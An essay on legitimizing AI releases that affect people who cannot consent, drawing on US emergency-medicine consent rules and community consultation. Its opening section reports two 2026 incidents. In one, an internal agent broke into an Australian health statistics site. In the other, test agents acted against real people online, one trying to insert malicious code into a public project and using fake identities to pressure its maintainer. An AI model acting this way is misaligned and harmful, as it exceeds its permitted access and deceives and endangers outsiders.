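# Legitimizing AI deployments that affect people who cannot individually consent: lessons from emergency medical research

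## Who is affected by an AI release without having agreed to it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For each new model, the company decides whether to make it available, when, to whom and with what safeguards, sometimes after outside testers have examined it. This release decision affects a great many people who had no part in it.

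Some of the people affected by an AI release are its users, who accept terms of service when they open an account. This agreement gives them little say. Anouk Ruhaak, in a Mozilla Foundation passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Collective Consent*, observes that people on a social media platform must either sign the licence agreement or leave, and proposes that they negotiate it collectively instead. Chatbot users face much the same choice. Still, users know that they are dealing with a product, and they can close the account.

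Other people are affected by a model because someone else chose to use it. A lawyer drafts a brief with a chatbot, and an invented citation hurts the client's case. A school tries automated feedback on homework, or an employer starts using software to sort job applications. The client, the pupil and the applicant never saw any terms of service, but an identifiable person or institution made the choice and owes them an explanation, so they have someone to complain to.

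The remaining group is affected non-users, people whom an AI system affects even though they neither use it nor have accepted its terms. In Ruhaak's example from medical data, a patient who shares records of a genetic cancer also reveals information about relatives who were not asked. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can affect outsiders far more directly.

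### Two incidents in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later.

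According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, but he found the delay in reporting unacceptable. The government closed the portal, which was popular with researchers and academics according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), so some people outside OpenAI lost access to it. The company apologized. In late September, the government had yet to determine who was legally responsible, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported.

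The other incident took place in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity and worked with the platform that hosts the project to notify the users the agent had contacted. It found no resulting harm.

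Neither incident followed from a public release. OpenAI's agent was internal, and AISI had deliberately switched off protections and allowed internet access. Customers cannot buy either configuration. The two cases therefore do not measure how dangerous a released model is, and AISI does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But they do show that a model can affect identifiable non-users before it goes on sale. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The maintainer had no say in that judgment. Nobody at Services Australia had a say either, and OpenAI did not tell them about the incident for twelve weeks.

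### Why nobody can ask everyone

The standard rule in medicine is to ask people before exposing them to a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out what this involves. The doctor or researcher discloses the relevant facts, and the patient understands them, is capable of deciding, and agrees voluntarily and without threats. The requirement has force because the patient may also refuse. A capable adult Jehovah's Witness can turn down a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if every doctor recommends it, and a patient who has agreed can later change their mind.

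An AI developer could do the same for its users, with something much better than a box to tick, but it would struggle to do so for affected non-users because it cannot tell who they are. Any list OpenAI drew up in May would have left out an Australian statistics portal, unless it covered every organization with a public website. The maintainer was one of a great many people who look after public software.

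Even if a developer could reach everyone affected by a release, it could not give them the full disclosure that a surgeon gives a patient, because tests before release leave too much unknown. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) explains why. Benchmarks, the standardized tests on which developers compare models, may target known capabilities and miss unknown ones, and laboratory results may not carry over to the setting in which people use the model. Some consequences, such as job losses, are not properties of the model, so no test of the model will find them.

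Developers also cannot limit a model's effects to the people who want it, as a hospital can limit treatment to patients who agree. If courts have to check whether every citation is real, or if voters stop trusting recordings, everyone in the country is affected, whether or not they wanted the model.

A patient who refuses treatment decides only for themselves, but when an AI release affects everyone together, one person's refusal would stop it for all of them, including those who would have benefited. In a large group, someone would almost certainly refuse. Suppose that a developer needs the agreement of 100,000 people, and that each of them, independently, is 99.99% likely to agree. The chance that they all agree is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about one in 22,000. For a whole population, it is practically zero. A majority vote could replace unanimity, and for many decisions that is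 sensible, but it is not informed consent, because it no longer protects individuals from what other people decide.

Even if all this could be solved, a yes-or-no question at the end of development might be the wrong question to ask. Comparing medicine and technology in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) finds that patients seldom dispute the purpose of medicine. They want to get well, so consent need only cover the treatment on offer. With technology, people often dispute the purpose itself. Asveld cites opponents of 3G telephone masts, who objected that the masts served only luxury because the existing network was more than sufficient. A consent form listing the masts' risks would not have addressed that objection. Asveld concludes that technology calls for a more extensive procedure than medicine, one that includes the choices made before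 a product exists and gives each individual less power to decide. This reduction in individual power is a real loss, and any substitute for consent has to make up for it.

Acting without everyone's consent is not necessarily wrong. Governments change traffic rules in ways that alter who dies on the roads, and an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone thinks each citizen must first agree, even when the change is an experiment. But voters can remove a government. The same entry suggests that the need for robust consent grows with the risk, with the controversy over values, and when the person in charge has a conflict of interest and no supervisor. A company deciding whether to release its own product has an obvious stake in the decision, so the comparison with traffic rules is a weaker justification for acting without everyone's consent than it might seem.

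### Is a release an experiment on society?

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor describes AI deployment as experimentation on people. Bioethicists wrote rules for such research after the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service ran research on syphilis for four decades. Taylor argues that technology companies now experiment on people constantly without any comparable check. Examples include biometric and payment systems tried out in refugee camps, and the software industry's "continual beta", in which firms release unfinished products and watch what users do with them. Taylor considers generative AI the extreme case because it is entering the base layers of applications that people can hardly avoid, and the test site is no longer clearly separate from the rest of the world.

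The most useful part of Taylor's argument is the complaint that much regulation leaves safety to individuals who are in fact the subjects of the experiment. Advice from Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, supports this point. In August 2026, a month before Services Australia heard from OpenAI, ASD (2026) told organizations with online services to consider that AI agents might find and exploit their weaknesses at speed and scale. The advice is sound, but it makes people who did not release the agents responsible for protecting against them.

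Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, traces the idea that new technologies are social experiments to Roland Schinzinger and Mike Martin, two writers on engineering ethics, in the 1970s. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, argues that because new technologies can affect people at least as much as medical therapies do, anyone who wants strict ethical controls on medical experiments should want them for technological ones too. Mollen's account of testing gives another reason to see an AI release as an experiment. If developers can learn certain things about a model only by deploying it among people, then deployment is partly a way to learn them.

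Peterson is unpersuaded, and has criticized three motivations for calling new technologies experiments. The core objection is that people who argue about a technology want to know whether it is acceptable, and calling it an experiment doesn't help them decide. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who defends the label, restates the charge in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013): his proposal would replace the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. Other critics, whom Mollen cites before setting the debate aside, complain that the concept of an experiment now covers so much that it is no longer useful for analysis.

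The critics have the stronger case if the label is meant as a description. A medical trial has a written protocol, known participants, and someone who monitors the results and can stop it. A commercial release may have none of these, and then it resembles a trial only in that people may get hurt. The label works better as a demand that whoever releases a technology keep watching it and be able to stop it. Many releases fail to meet this demand, and one could check whether a given release does. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, however, nobody has formally tried this approach in an institution.

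Whether the event is called an experiment, a product launch or a security exercise matters little to the question of consent, because other people chose the risk that the software maintainer faced. Taylor's closing demand that the debate go beyond "AI safety" to "AI legitimacy" does not depend on the label either.

### Legitimacy, and a precedent from emergency medicine

A decision is legitimate when the people it binds, including those who disagree with it, have good reason to accept it. Legitimacy is different from being right or safe. A voter whose party loses a fair election may think the result is a disaster and still have reason to accept it. People have no such reason to accept a decree from someone with no authority to issue it, even if the decree is wise. Similarly, a developer might release a model that harms no one without having had the standing to take that risk on everyone's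 behalf. Between a doctor and a patient, the most familiar source of legitimacy is consent. When consent can't be obtained, a decision is legitimate only if something else gives people good reason to accept it.

Medicine has had to look for a way other than consent to justify risks to people who cannot be asked. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot consent, and relatives often cannot arrive in time, yet many physicians believe that emergency care cannot improve unless researchers test treatments on such patients. Since 1996 a US federal rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed certain emergency trials to enrol patients without their consent if, among other conditions, the researchers first consult representatives of the affected communities and publicly disclose their plans. Medical papers call the rule EFIC, for "exception from informed consent"; a plainer name is the emergency exception.

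## When may doctors experiment on patients without consent?

In 1962, the US Congress made consent a legal requirement in drug research. This followed the thalidomide disaster, in which doctors had given women a drug without telling them it was experimental. The House of Representatives wanted consent required in every trial, but the final law let researchers go ahead without it where they thought getting it was "not feasible" or, in their professional judgment, against the patient's interests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, later decided this standard was out of date and issued a stricter one in 1981. According to FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent; Proposed Rule* (1995), the researcher and an independent doctor now had to certify that the patient's life was in danger, that neither the patient nor a legal representative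 could consent in time, and that no accepted treatment offered an equal or better chance of survival.

The 1981 rule suits a doctor who wants to try an experimental drug on one dying patient, but not a trial. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random because they do not know which treatment is better, so they cannot honestly certify that the new one is best. The FDA allowed a few trials by interpreting the rule loosely.

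Trials funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) faced a different obstacle. A committee called an institutional review board must approve research on people. Under HHS rules, a board could waive consent only if the research carried no more than minimal risk, and boards often could not say that about an experimental treatment for a stopped heart. Some boards instead approved "deferred consent", in which researchers enrolled the patient first and asked the patient or family for approval later. In August 1993 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, told review boards that deferred consent did not count as consent. The FDA agreed, because nobody can refuse an injection after receiving it. Without deferred consent, most emergency trials had no lawful way to proceed.

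### How the 1996 rule came about

Doctors kept treating emergency patients, often with methods that nobody had tested properly. One review board refused to approve a trial that would have randomly assigned cardiac-arrest patients to a high or standard dose of epinephrine (adrenaline). Some doctors at the same institution were already using the high dose and others were not. Their patients faced much the same risks as they would have in the trial, but nobody learned which dose was better.

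In May 1994 a House subcommittee chaired by Representative Ron Wyden heard researchers, manufacturers and ethicists describe such problems. That October the American Heart Association and the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine held a conference that produced a consensus statement in favour of waiving consent under set safeguards. The FDA and NIH held a public forum in January 1995, where most participants wanted a new rule. A minority objected that one cannot assume unconscious patients would choose to take part, and argued that leaving them out respects their autonomy.

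A presidential commission had raised the same doubt in 1983. The law presumes that an unconscious patient would agree to life-saving treatment, but the commission noted that this presumption covers standard care, and that it was much less clear whether anyone should presume agreement to an experiment. The FDA answered with clinical equipoise, which exists when at least a reasonable minority of medical professionals think the new treatment is as good as the standard one or better. Doctors then do not knowingly give anyone inferior care. This is a good answer to people who worry about medical outcomes, but a weaker one to someone who objects to being a research subject at all, just as some people refuse blood transfusions whatever the odds.

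The FDA published its proposal on 21 September 1995 and allowed 45 days for comment. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) records about 90 comments, 16 of them opposed. The supporters included medical societies, manufacturers' associations, and groups for people with stroke and brain injury. The opponents were mostly individuals who objected to waiving consent under any circumstances, and some complained that the agency was hurrying under pressure from researchers. The final rule appeared on 2 October 1996, the same day that HHS issued a matching waiver for research under its own rules. The FDA rule took effect a month later.

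### Can asking for consent do harm?

The FDA considered the absence of consent serious enough to call for extra protections. Fifteen years later, a group based at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) argued that in some emergencies it is wrong to ask for consent. In *Effect of consent rituals on mortality in emergency care research*, Roberts, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2011) drew on CRASH-2, an international trial of tranexamic acid, a drug for severe bleeding after injury.

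They reasoned that tranexamic acid works less well the later a patient receives it, and that obtaining consent takes time. They took the length of the delay from an earlier trial, CRASH-1, which tested steroids for head injury. *Research in emergency situations* (CRASH Trial Management Group, 2004) reports that patients entered that trial 1.2 hours sooner in hospitals that waived relatives' consent than in hospitals that required it (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.8 hours). Combining this delay with the drug's declining benefit, they estimated that about one sixth of CRASH-2 patients missed the chance to benefit from a life-saving drug, according to LSHTM's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011). They concluded that seeking consent is itself unethical if it delays a treatment enough to weaken or hide its effect.

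The estimate is rough. The delay comes from a different trial with different patients. Ethics committees, rather than random assignment, decided which hospitals waived consent, so hospitals with a waiver may have been quicker for other reasons. Still, finding a relative, explaining a trial and getting a signature very likely takes some time, and even a short delay matters for a patient who is bleeding to death.

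Critics replied to the letter in *The Lancet*. Epstein and Wilson (2011) agreed that consent in an emergency is a ritual that fails to respect autonomy, but feared that drug companies would exploit its removal. Zutlevics, chair of an Australian hospital ethics committee, thought the argument relied on hindsight, because tranexamic acid turned out to work and the conclusion would have been very different for a useless or harmful drug. Roberts and colleagues answered that a delay would obscure a harmful effect just as it obscures a helpful one. That is true and matters for what a trial can teach, but it doesn't answer the objection as it applies to the patients in the trial. Nobody knows before a trial whether the drug will help them. CRASH-1 found that steroids increased deaths, so patients who got their steroids late, or never, because of a consent form lost nothing by it.

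Roberts and colleagues replied to Epstein and Wilson that protecting patients from bad trials is a job for ethics committees, and that seriously ill patients and distressed relatives should not have to do it. This relies heavily on the committee and the standards it applies. The US rule is more cautious than their proposal, which would drop the consent procedure even for some conscious patients with relatives at hand. US researchers still have to ask for consent whenever there is time.

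### The conditions, applied to a trial

eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the online text of the regulation, sets out seven conditions, several of which have parts of their own. A review board must find and document that a trial meets every one of them, and a licensed doctor who takes no part in the trial must agree. Community consultation is one item on the list, and it cannot make up for a failure on any other. If a whole city supported a trial but a proven and satisfactory treatment already existed, the board would have to refuse.

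Suppose researchers want to test a drug that might protect the brain when the heart stops. Paramedics would resuscitate every patient in the usual way and also inject either the drug or a placebo, chosen at random.

The rule requires a life-threatening situation, which cardiac arrest clearly is, so that researchers can't waive consent in studies that could wait. Death need not be minutes away, and FDA guidance accepts stroke and head injury. It excludes people who have been in a coma for a long time, because researchers then have time to look for a representative.

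Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, so that nobody withholds good care for the sake of an experiment. The cardiac-arrest trial meets this condition. In 1995 the FDA put the number of sudden cardiac arrests in the United States at about 350,000 a year. In some large cities perhaps 1 to 3% of patients survived to leave hospital, and the best results anywhere were around 25%. The agency calls a treatment unsatisfactory if it fails to prevent a significant proportion of deaths or permanent disabilities. Some commenters reasonably feared that such loose terms would invite abuse, since almost any emergency that still kills many people fits the description. But the trial must also be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective, so a board should turn it down if earlier research has already answered its question.

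Consent must be infeasible, which under the rule means that the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, treatment has to start before a legal representative could consent for them, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. These criteria stop researchers from enrolling people without consent when they could have asked. The trial meets this requirement because no one can predict which of a city's residents will collapse next month.

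Taking part must offer patients the prospect of direct benefit. This condition is the main safeguard against using unconscious people purely for the good of others. Opponents of the rule had cited the Nazi experiments and the radiation experiments that US researchers conducted without consent. Researchers need animal or other preclinical evidence that the drug could help the patients in the study, and its risks must be reasonable given how ill those patients are and what standard care can do. A study that only drew blood to learn how the brain fails would not qualify, even if it produced valuable knowledge.

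The FDA reasons that patients who get the placebo are no worse off than if there had been no trial, because they still receive standard care. This shows only that the trial doesn't harm them. Their prospect of benefit comes from the chance they had, before random assignment, of getting the drug.

The researchers must also show that they could not practicably run the trial with consenting patients alone. Without this requirement, they might waive consent just because it is easier. One commenter found the requirement inconsistent, because if taking part is good for patients, those who cannot consent should not be excluded just because enough others can. The FDA replied that nobody has a right to a place in a trial, and that consent from the patient is better than consent from a representative, which is better than no consent. Researchers should therefore rely on representatives only if they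 need to, and enroll patients without any consent only if that is not enough. They may include people who cannot consent if leaving them out would bias the results or unduly delay the research. The cardiac-arrest trial easily meets the requirement, because a patient whose heart has stopped is never able to consent.

The researchers must also use scientific evidence to define the therapeutic window, the time within which the treatment can still work. They have to commit to trying to reach the patient's representative within that window and report their efforts to the board. Otherwise they could use the emergency as a reason not to try. If the window for the brain drug is fifteen minutes, paramedics will seldom get consent. But if the patient's wife is present, has legal authority to decide, and there is time to explain the trial, they must ask her, using a procedure and form that the board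 has approved. If there is time only to tell her briefly about the trial and she objects, they cannot enroll her husband.

A patient's brother may have no legal authority to consent, but the rule still allows him to object. If the researchers cannot reach a representative, they must try to give him the opportunity. This is the last point at which someone who knows the patient can keep the patient out of the study.

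### What the added protections do

The FDA added family objection and other protections because patients cannot protect themselves. The best known is community consultation, a two-way exchange with representatives of the people among whom the trial will take place. An argument about fairness helps explain its purpose. The FDA had suggested that requiring relatives' consent tends to keep minority and poorer patients out of research. The Indian Health Service, a federal agency that serves Native Americans, pointed out that this happens for two different reasons. A waiver of consent gives patients a fairer chance of taking part if researchers cannot find their relatives because the family has no telephone, but it overrides relatives who would have refused because they distrust research. The FDA agreed and stated that it would not consider a rule for situations in which people would refuse if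 asked.

Consultation is one way for a board to learn whether it faces such a situation, but the board still decides. When commenters asked whether a community could veto a trial, the FDA answered that the board must listen, consider the support and the concerns, and then approve, modify or reject the trial itself. The board may also try to exclude certain groups from the trial or call for wider discussion. Communities can only advise, except that tribal governments that already had the power to refuse research on their land kept it. The FDA also left in place state laws that forbid research without consent.

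Before the trial starts, the researchers must publicly disclose their plans and the risks and expected benefits. This prevents them from experimenting in secret and gives residents a chance to object. Some industry commenters worried about revealing confidential information, and one argued that compulsory disclosure might take property without compensation. The FDA replied that a company that wants to keep its information private need not use the exception. After the trial, the researchers must publish the results and the participants' age, gender and race. People can then see who bore the risk, and other researchers have less reason to repeat the experiment on more patients who cannot consent.

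A trial may take years, and a drug can prove harmful long before the end. The rule therefore requires a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews the results as they come in. Its members have no financial interest in the outcome and have not helped to design or run the trial. Some commenters thought the committee unnecessary because the FDA and the review board already oversee the research, but the FDA pointed out that neither receives outcome data on an ongoing basis. Formally, the committee advises the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), so it can recommend changing or stopping the trial but cannot order either.

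Finally, researchers must tell the patient about the trial as soon as feasible, or tell a representative or relative if the patient remains incapacitated. Patients who later recover must be told too. If a patient dies before anyone has reached the family, researchers should inform the family afterwards where they can. Later notice is not a form of consent, just as deferred consent was not, but anyone still in the trial may leave without losing care. This right protects patients when a treatment lasts weeks. In the cardiac-arrest trial, the injection is long over, so a survivor can refuse only what remains, such as follow-up visits. The FDA does not let people withdraw data that researchers have already collected.

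The FDA also reviews each such trial itself, under a separate application. If a review board turns a trial down, it must put its reasons in writing. The sponsor can still try another board, but it must pass those reasons on to the FDA and to any other board that considers the same or a similar trial.

### A trial that fails

Now suppose the same researchers test the drug in a hospital, on patients whose hearts stop during a planned operation, a known complication of the procedure. The condition is just as deadly, the drug just as promising, and the time to treat it just as short. The patients are unconscious when they need the drug, but they were awake the day before, and the hospital had to discuss the risks of the operation with them anyway.

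This trial cannot go ahead without consent because the researchers can identify the likely patients in advance. The FDA gives surgery with a known severe complication as an example of a case in which prior consent may be feasible. The researchers would have to ask everyone before the operation and enrol only those who agreed, leaving out patients who refused or never decided. If one operation in fifty leads to a cardiac arrest, they would need about fifty conversations for each eligible patient, which is tedious but possible. At one in fifty thousand it might not be, and the FDA acknowledges that asking in advance becomes problematic as a complication gets rarer and the people at risk get harder to identify. Whatever the researchers heard at a public meeting, they would still need prior consent for the one-in-fifty trial.

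### The waiver for minimal-risk research

Most research without consent in the United States takes place outside emergencies. HHS rules have allowed review boards to waive consent for minimal-risk studies since 1991. A 2016 law gave the FDA the power to allow the same waivers, which it did through *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), a regulation that took effect in January 2024. The study must carry no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver. If it uses identifiable information or biological samples, it must also be impracticable without using them in identifiable form. The waiver must not harm the participants' rights and welfare, and researchers should give them further information afterwards where appropriate. The patients need not be in danger or stand to benefit, and nobody has to consult a community.

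Propes, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of approaches to informed consent in recent high-impact clinical trials*, examined a year of trials with US sites published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. Of 149 trials, 15 went ahead without prospective written consent, and these 15 included 93.1% of all participants, or nearly 3 million people. Thirteen of them used the minimal-risk waiver and one was exempt as a study of a public programme. Only one used the emergency exception, and it enrolled 49 patients in the United States.

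A few very large studies account for much of the 93.1%, and a single trial enrolled more than half of the people included under the waiver. Ten of the 15 trials assigned whole groups of patients to one approach or another, which makes it hard to ask each person for consent. In 11 of the 15, the treatment was not urgent. Review boards disagree about what counts as minimal risk. Some hold that randomly assigning patients to one of two standard treatments exceeds it, while others have approved such trials without consent.

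Under the waiver, researchers can enrol millions of people with few added protections because the risk is small. The emergency exception permits serious risk, but only for patients who might benefit themselves and only with all the protections in place. Neither rule allows a study that carries more than minimal risk and offers its participants no direct benefit.

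## How is a community consulted and informed?

The emergency exception requires researchers to consult representatives of the affected communities, but it does not define those communities or specify a consultation method or the number of people to consult. Commenters on the proposed rule wrote more about community consultation and public disclosure than about any other part of it. Most supported the idea, many asked what it meant in practice, and some thought nobody could comply.

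Several commenters wanted a simpler requirement that would let a review board rely on its existing outside member, consult only where a patient organization existed, or record that consultation was not feasible. A more radical proposal was that boards add members from the affected groups and ensure that those members' preferences prevailed. The FDA replied in 1996 that none of these would be enough by itself, because this kind of research needed broader discussion. It suggested public meetings, separate panels of residents and additional outside board members, and thought that boards would probably need several methods.

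Most of the practical detail comes from the FDA's guidance on the emergency exception, issued in 2011 and updated in 2013. Its recommendations are not binding, so researchers may use other methods that satisfy the regulation.

### Neighbours or patients?

The FDA reads the rule as referring to two communities. The first is geographic and covers the hospital's city or region, or several states if a trauma center serves them all, along with the paramedics and emergency staff who work there. The second is people who share a characteristic that makes them more likely to end up in the trial. Where the two differ, researchers should consult both. To find the second group, the FDA suggests checking the age, sex and ethnicity of the last 50 to 100 patients who came to the emergency room with the condition. For example, researchers studying seizures in children should reach parents of children with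 neurological impairments, and those studying car-crash injuries should reach teenage boys, perhaps through high schools.

*Does experience matter?*, by Scicluna, Ali and colleagues, describes a continuing debate over which community should take priority. People at risk of the condition have the better claim to be heard, since they would bear the trial's risks and often know what the illness is like. The FDA expects them to give the most meaningful feedback because they have an interest in finding effective treatments. But that interest may also make them more willing than others to accept an experiment. Some emergencies, such as being hit by a car, can happen to almost anyone, so there is hardly any distinct at-risk group to consult.

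People who have been in these trials, or who made decisions for someone who was, mostly want consultation to involve people with relevant experience. *Patient and Surrogate Views of Community Consultation for Emergency Research* (Pentz, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) analysed interviews from two trials in which 90% of participants thought consultation valuable. Asked whom it was most important to involve, 43% named the medical community, 41% named people with a connection to the condition, and only 5% suggested the general public in the area. The preference for the medical community is a problem for anyone who sees consultation as an outside check on the medical profession.

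A trial team's choice of community can change whom it hears from. One example is a trial of extreme cooling in Pittsburgh and Baltimore, for patients whose hearts had stopped from blood loss after a gunshot or stab wound. Only 5 to 10% of such patients survive. Surgeons would pump cold salt water into the aorta, cooling the body to 10–15°C, to give themselves more time to repair the wound. *Defining “Community” and “Consultation” for Emergency Research* (Tisherman, 2018) explains that such wounds mostly affect young Black men, whom researchers seldom reach through ordinary community events.

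The Pittsburgh team began with town halls and meetings with the city's Commission on Human Relations and a university advisory board on minority health. Both bodies saw the possible benefit but doubted that the team was reaching the people at risk. In response, the researchers used hospital trauma records to direct a telephone survey to the at-risk community and put questionnaires in the trauma clinic. About 70% of respondents said they would take part or let a relative do so. Tisherman, who led the trial, went to community events in east and west Baltimore with a research coordinator and reports overwhelmingly positive responses. An investigator's account of support for their own trial should be treated with some caution.

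After finding the right community, researchers still have to work out who may speak for it. The FDA's list of representatives includes elected officials, but informing them alone is not enough. The list also includes clergy, activists, leaders of advocacy groups, tribal leaders, school officials and "other interested individuals". This definition is so broad that a person who attends a meeting out of curiosity can count as a representative, though nobody chose them. Researchers may also define a community differently from its members. Tisherman cites a study in which almost all patients in an urban emergency department identified with a community based on geography or religion, not race or ethnicity.

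### What the review board does with the answers

The FDA recommends that the review board consider the trial's protocol and consultation plan together. The researchers then consult the community, telling people about the risks and expected benefits and stating clearly that they will enrol most patients without consent. They may not promote the treatment as safe or effective. Afterwards, the board reviews the protocol again in light of what people said, and votes.

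The amount of consultation needed depends on the trial. A trial testing a new treatment against a placebo may need a great deal, while a comparison involving a well-known product may need less. Each board judges this for its own area. *Variation of community consultation and public disclosure*, a study of a pediatric trial at several hospitals, argues that the regulation is open to broad interpretation because it is vague.

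The FDA encourages board members to attend the consultations, so that they don't depend on the researchers' summary. It also warns them not to treat a lack of attendance as agreement. If few people respond, the board can ask for further efforts or hold a consultation itself. Excluding a group that objects, such as a religious one, works only if someone can identify its members in an emergency. Strenuous objections from a community may lead the board to refuse the trial there. A board that approves a trial despite opposition should record the objection and its reasons in the minutes.

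Tisherman notes that no standard exists for how much community support a trial needs. The board at UTHSCSA, a medical university in San Antonio, gives "approval in principle" before consultation, meaning it will probably approve the trial if consultation shows a "positive consensus" in the community. This gives public opinion more weight than the federal rule requires. It also means that residents first hear of a trial after the board has decided it is otherwise acceptable.

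### What each method can find out

A community's apparent support for a trial depends partly on how researchers ask about it. In *Community consultation in emergency research*, Contant, McCullough and colleagues (2017) put the same questions about a brain-injury trial to 456 county residents by random telephone calls, 566 people in and around a public hospital's waiting area, and 114 people at public meetings. They also randomized whether each question was worded positively or negatively. Both the method and the wording significantly affected approval (p < 0.001 for each).

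The answers also varied with what people were asked. Although the trial carried very low risk, only about 80% of respondents would take part. About 68% approved of the balance of risks and benefits, 58% of the waiver of consent, 54% of assigning treatments at random and 44% of the location. A research team could truthfully tell its board either that four in five respondents would join the trial or that more than two in five did not approve of waiving consent. The board therefore needs to see the questionnaire as well as the percentages.

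Random telephone surveys are the best of these methods for estimating what a whole population thinks. Contant and colleagues found them the most efficient and could ensure the desired demographic mix of respondents. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* lists a 2009 consultation that surveyed a representative sample of 2,418 people about trials in cardiac arrest and injury. But such surveys are expensive, and mobile numbers no longer show where someone lives. Tisherman also notes that they allow no dialogue between the community and investigators. Investigators may therefore record only a "no" from someone who misunderstands the trial or has a concern the survey doesn't list.

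Surveys in waiting rooms are easier to arrange. They reach people who use the hospital, including relatives who may one day have to make the decision for someone else. The interviewer can explain the trial and answer questions. But the sample includes only people who are there and agree to talk, often on a bad day, to someone who works for the trial.

Town halls, the form of consultation most people imagine, often disappoint. Tisherman reports poor attendance and little useful feedback at hospitals in the Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium, a research network for cardiac arrest and trauma. A researcher interviewed for *Ethical Challenges with EFIC Studies* remembers meetings with a handful of people and one or two questions. Investigators in the consortium did better when they went to groups that already met, such as Rotary clubs and churches. Those audiences are larger, but they leave out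 people who belong to no club or church.

Small groups give people time to explain what bothers them. Smischney, Pannu and colleagues (2018) at the Mayo Clinic held four focus groups about a planned trial and concluded in *Community consultation for planned emergent use research* that these gave better participation and more insight than community meetings. In the consortium, groups of people who had survived the condition under study were the most engaged. A group of ten can raise a problem the researchers had not considered, but it is too small to show how many people in the city share it.

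Public deliberation seeks considered opinions by having participants receive information, hear different arguments and discuss them before giving a view. Powers, Shore and colleagues (2019) presented it as a new method of consultation under the emergency exception. It suits questions on which people might change their minds, such as whether random assignment is fair. But it asks much more of participants than a survey does. They also hear far more about the trial than their neighbours do, so their views no longer show what an uninformed public thinks.

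Researchers increasingly use social media, online surveys and commercial survey panels. These are quick, and campaigns can target the area around a hospital. *Exception from informed consent trials* (2021) reports that consultation through social media was representative of the target communities. But a sample can match a city's population by age and race and still over-represent people who like answering surveys. An advertisement that people cannot reply to counts as public disclosure, not consultation, however many people see it.

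Disclosure has a different purpose from consultation. The FDA wants it to be broad enough that one can reasonably assume the wider community knows about the trial. A legal notice, a letter to specialists and an announcement to hospital staff are not enough, even together. The agency suggests mailings, newspapers, broadcasts and websites, in the languages that people in the area speak. Sponsors must send copies of what they published to the FDA's public docket. Awareness can still be very low. Tisherman cites surveys for three earlier trials in which only 5 to 10% of the public had heard of the study.

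### What trial staff thought consultation was for

RAMPART was a trial of drugs that paramedics gave to patients with status epilepticus, a prolonged and dangerous seizure. In *Community Consultation for Prehospital Research*, Dickert, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) surveyed the people who ran the trial. Twelve investigators and 16 coordinators replied, representing all 17 regional hubs. Every hub had used more than one consultation method, with a median of five. Visits to existing groups were the most common method, and staff generally preferred them. Open public meetings frustrated staff because few people attended and those meetings drew little response. Staff also found people with the condition more engaged and more supportive than others.

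The staff regarded the consultation as a success and considered several of its goals important, but they gave the least support to changing the study's design. The FDA expects investigators to hear concerns and make appropriate changes to their plans. The staff's view may be partly practical, because if one hub changed the dose or the eligibility rules after a meeting, its results would no longer fit with those of the other 16. Researchers who want advice on the design of a large trial therefore have to ask for it before they settle on a common protocol. The survey covers only 28 people in one trial, all of whom had a stake in calling their own work successful, but that stake makes their lukewarm support for changing the design more telling.

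### A trial of two sedatives

The most detailed recent account of a consultation is about a trial of ketamine and etomidate, two drugs doctors use to sedate critically ill patients before putting a breathing tube down the windpipe. Between April 2022 and August 2025, the trial enrolled 2,365 patients in 14 emergency departments and intensive care units at six hospitals. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team carried out the consultation and what it cost.

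This trial was an easy case in some respects, because the FDA had approved both drugs for this use and millions of people had received them over decades. Lewis and colleagues judged that the trial added little or no risk beyond that of ordinary care. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, from an NIH workshop on the subject, says it is unclear whether such comparisons need the emergency exception or could use the minimal-risk waiver.

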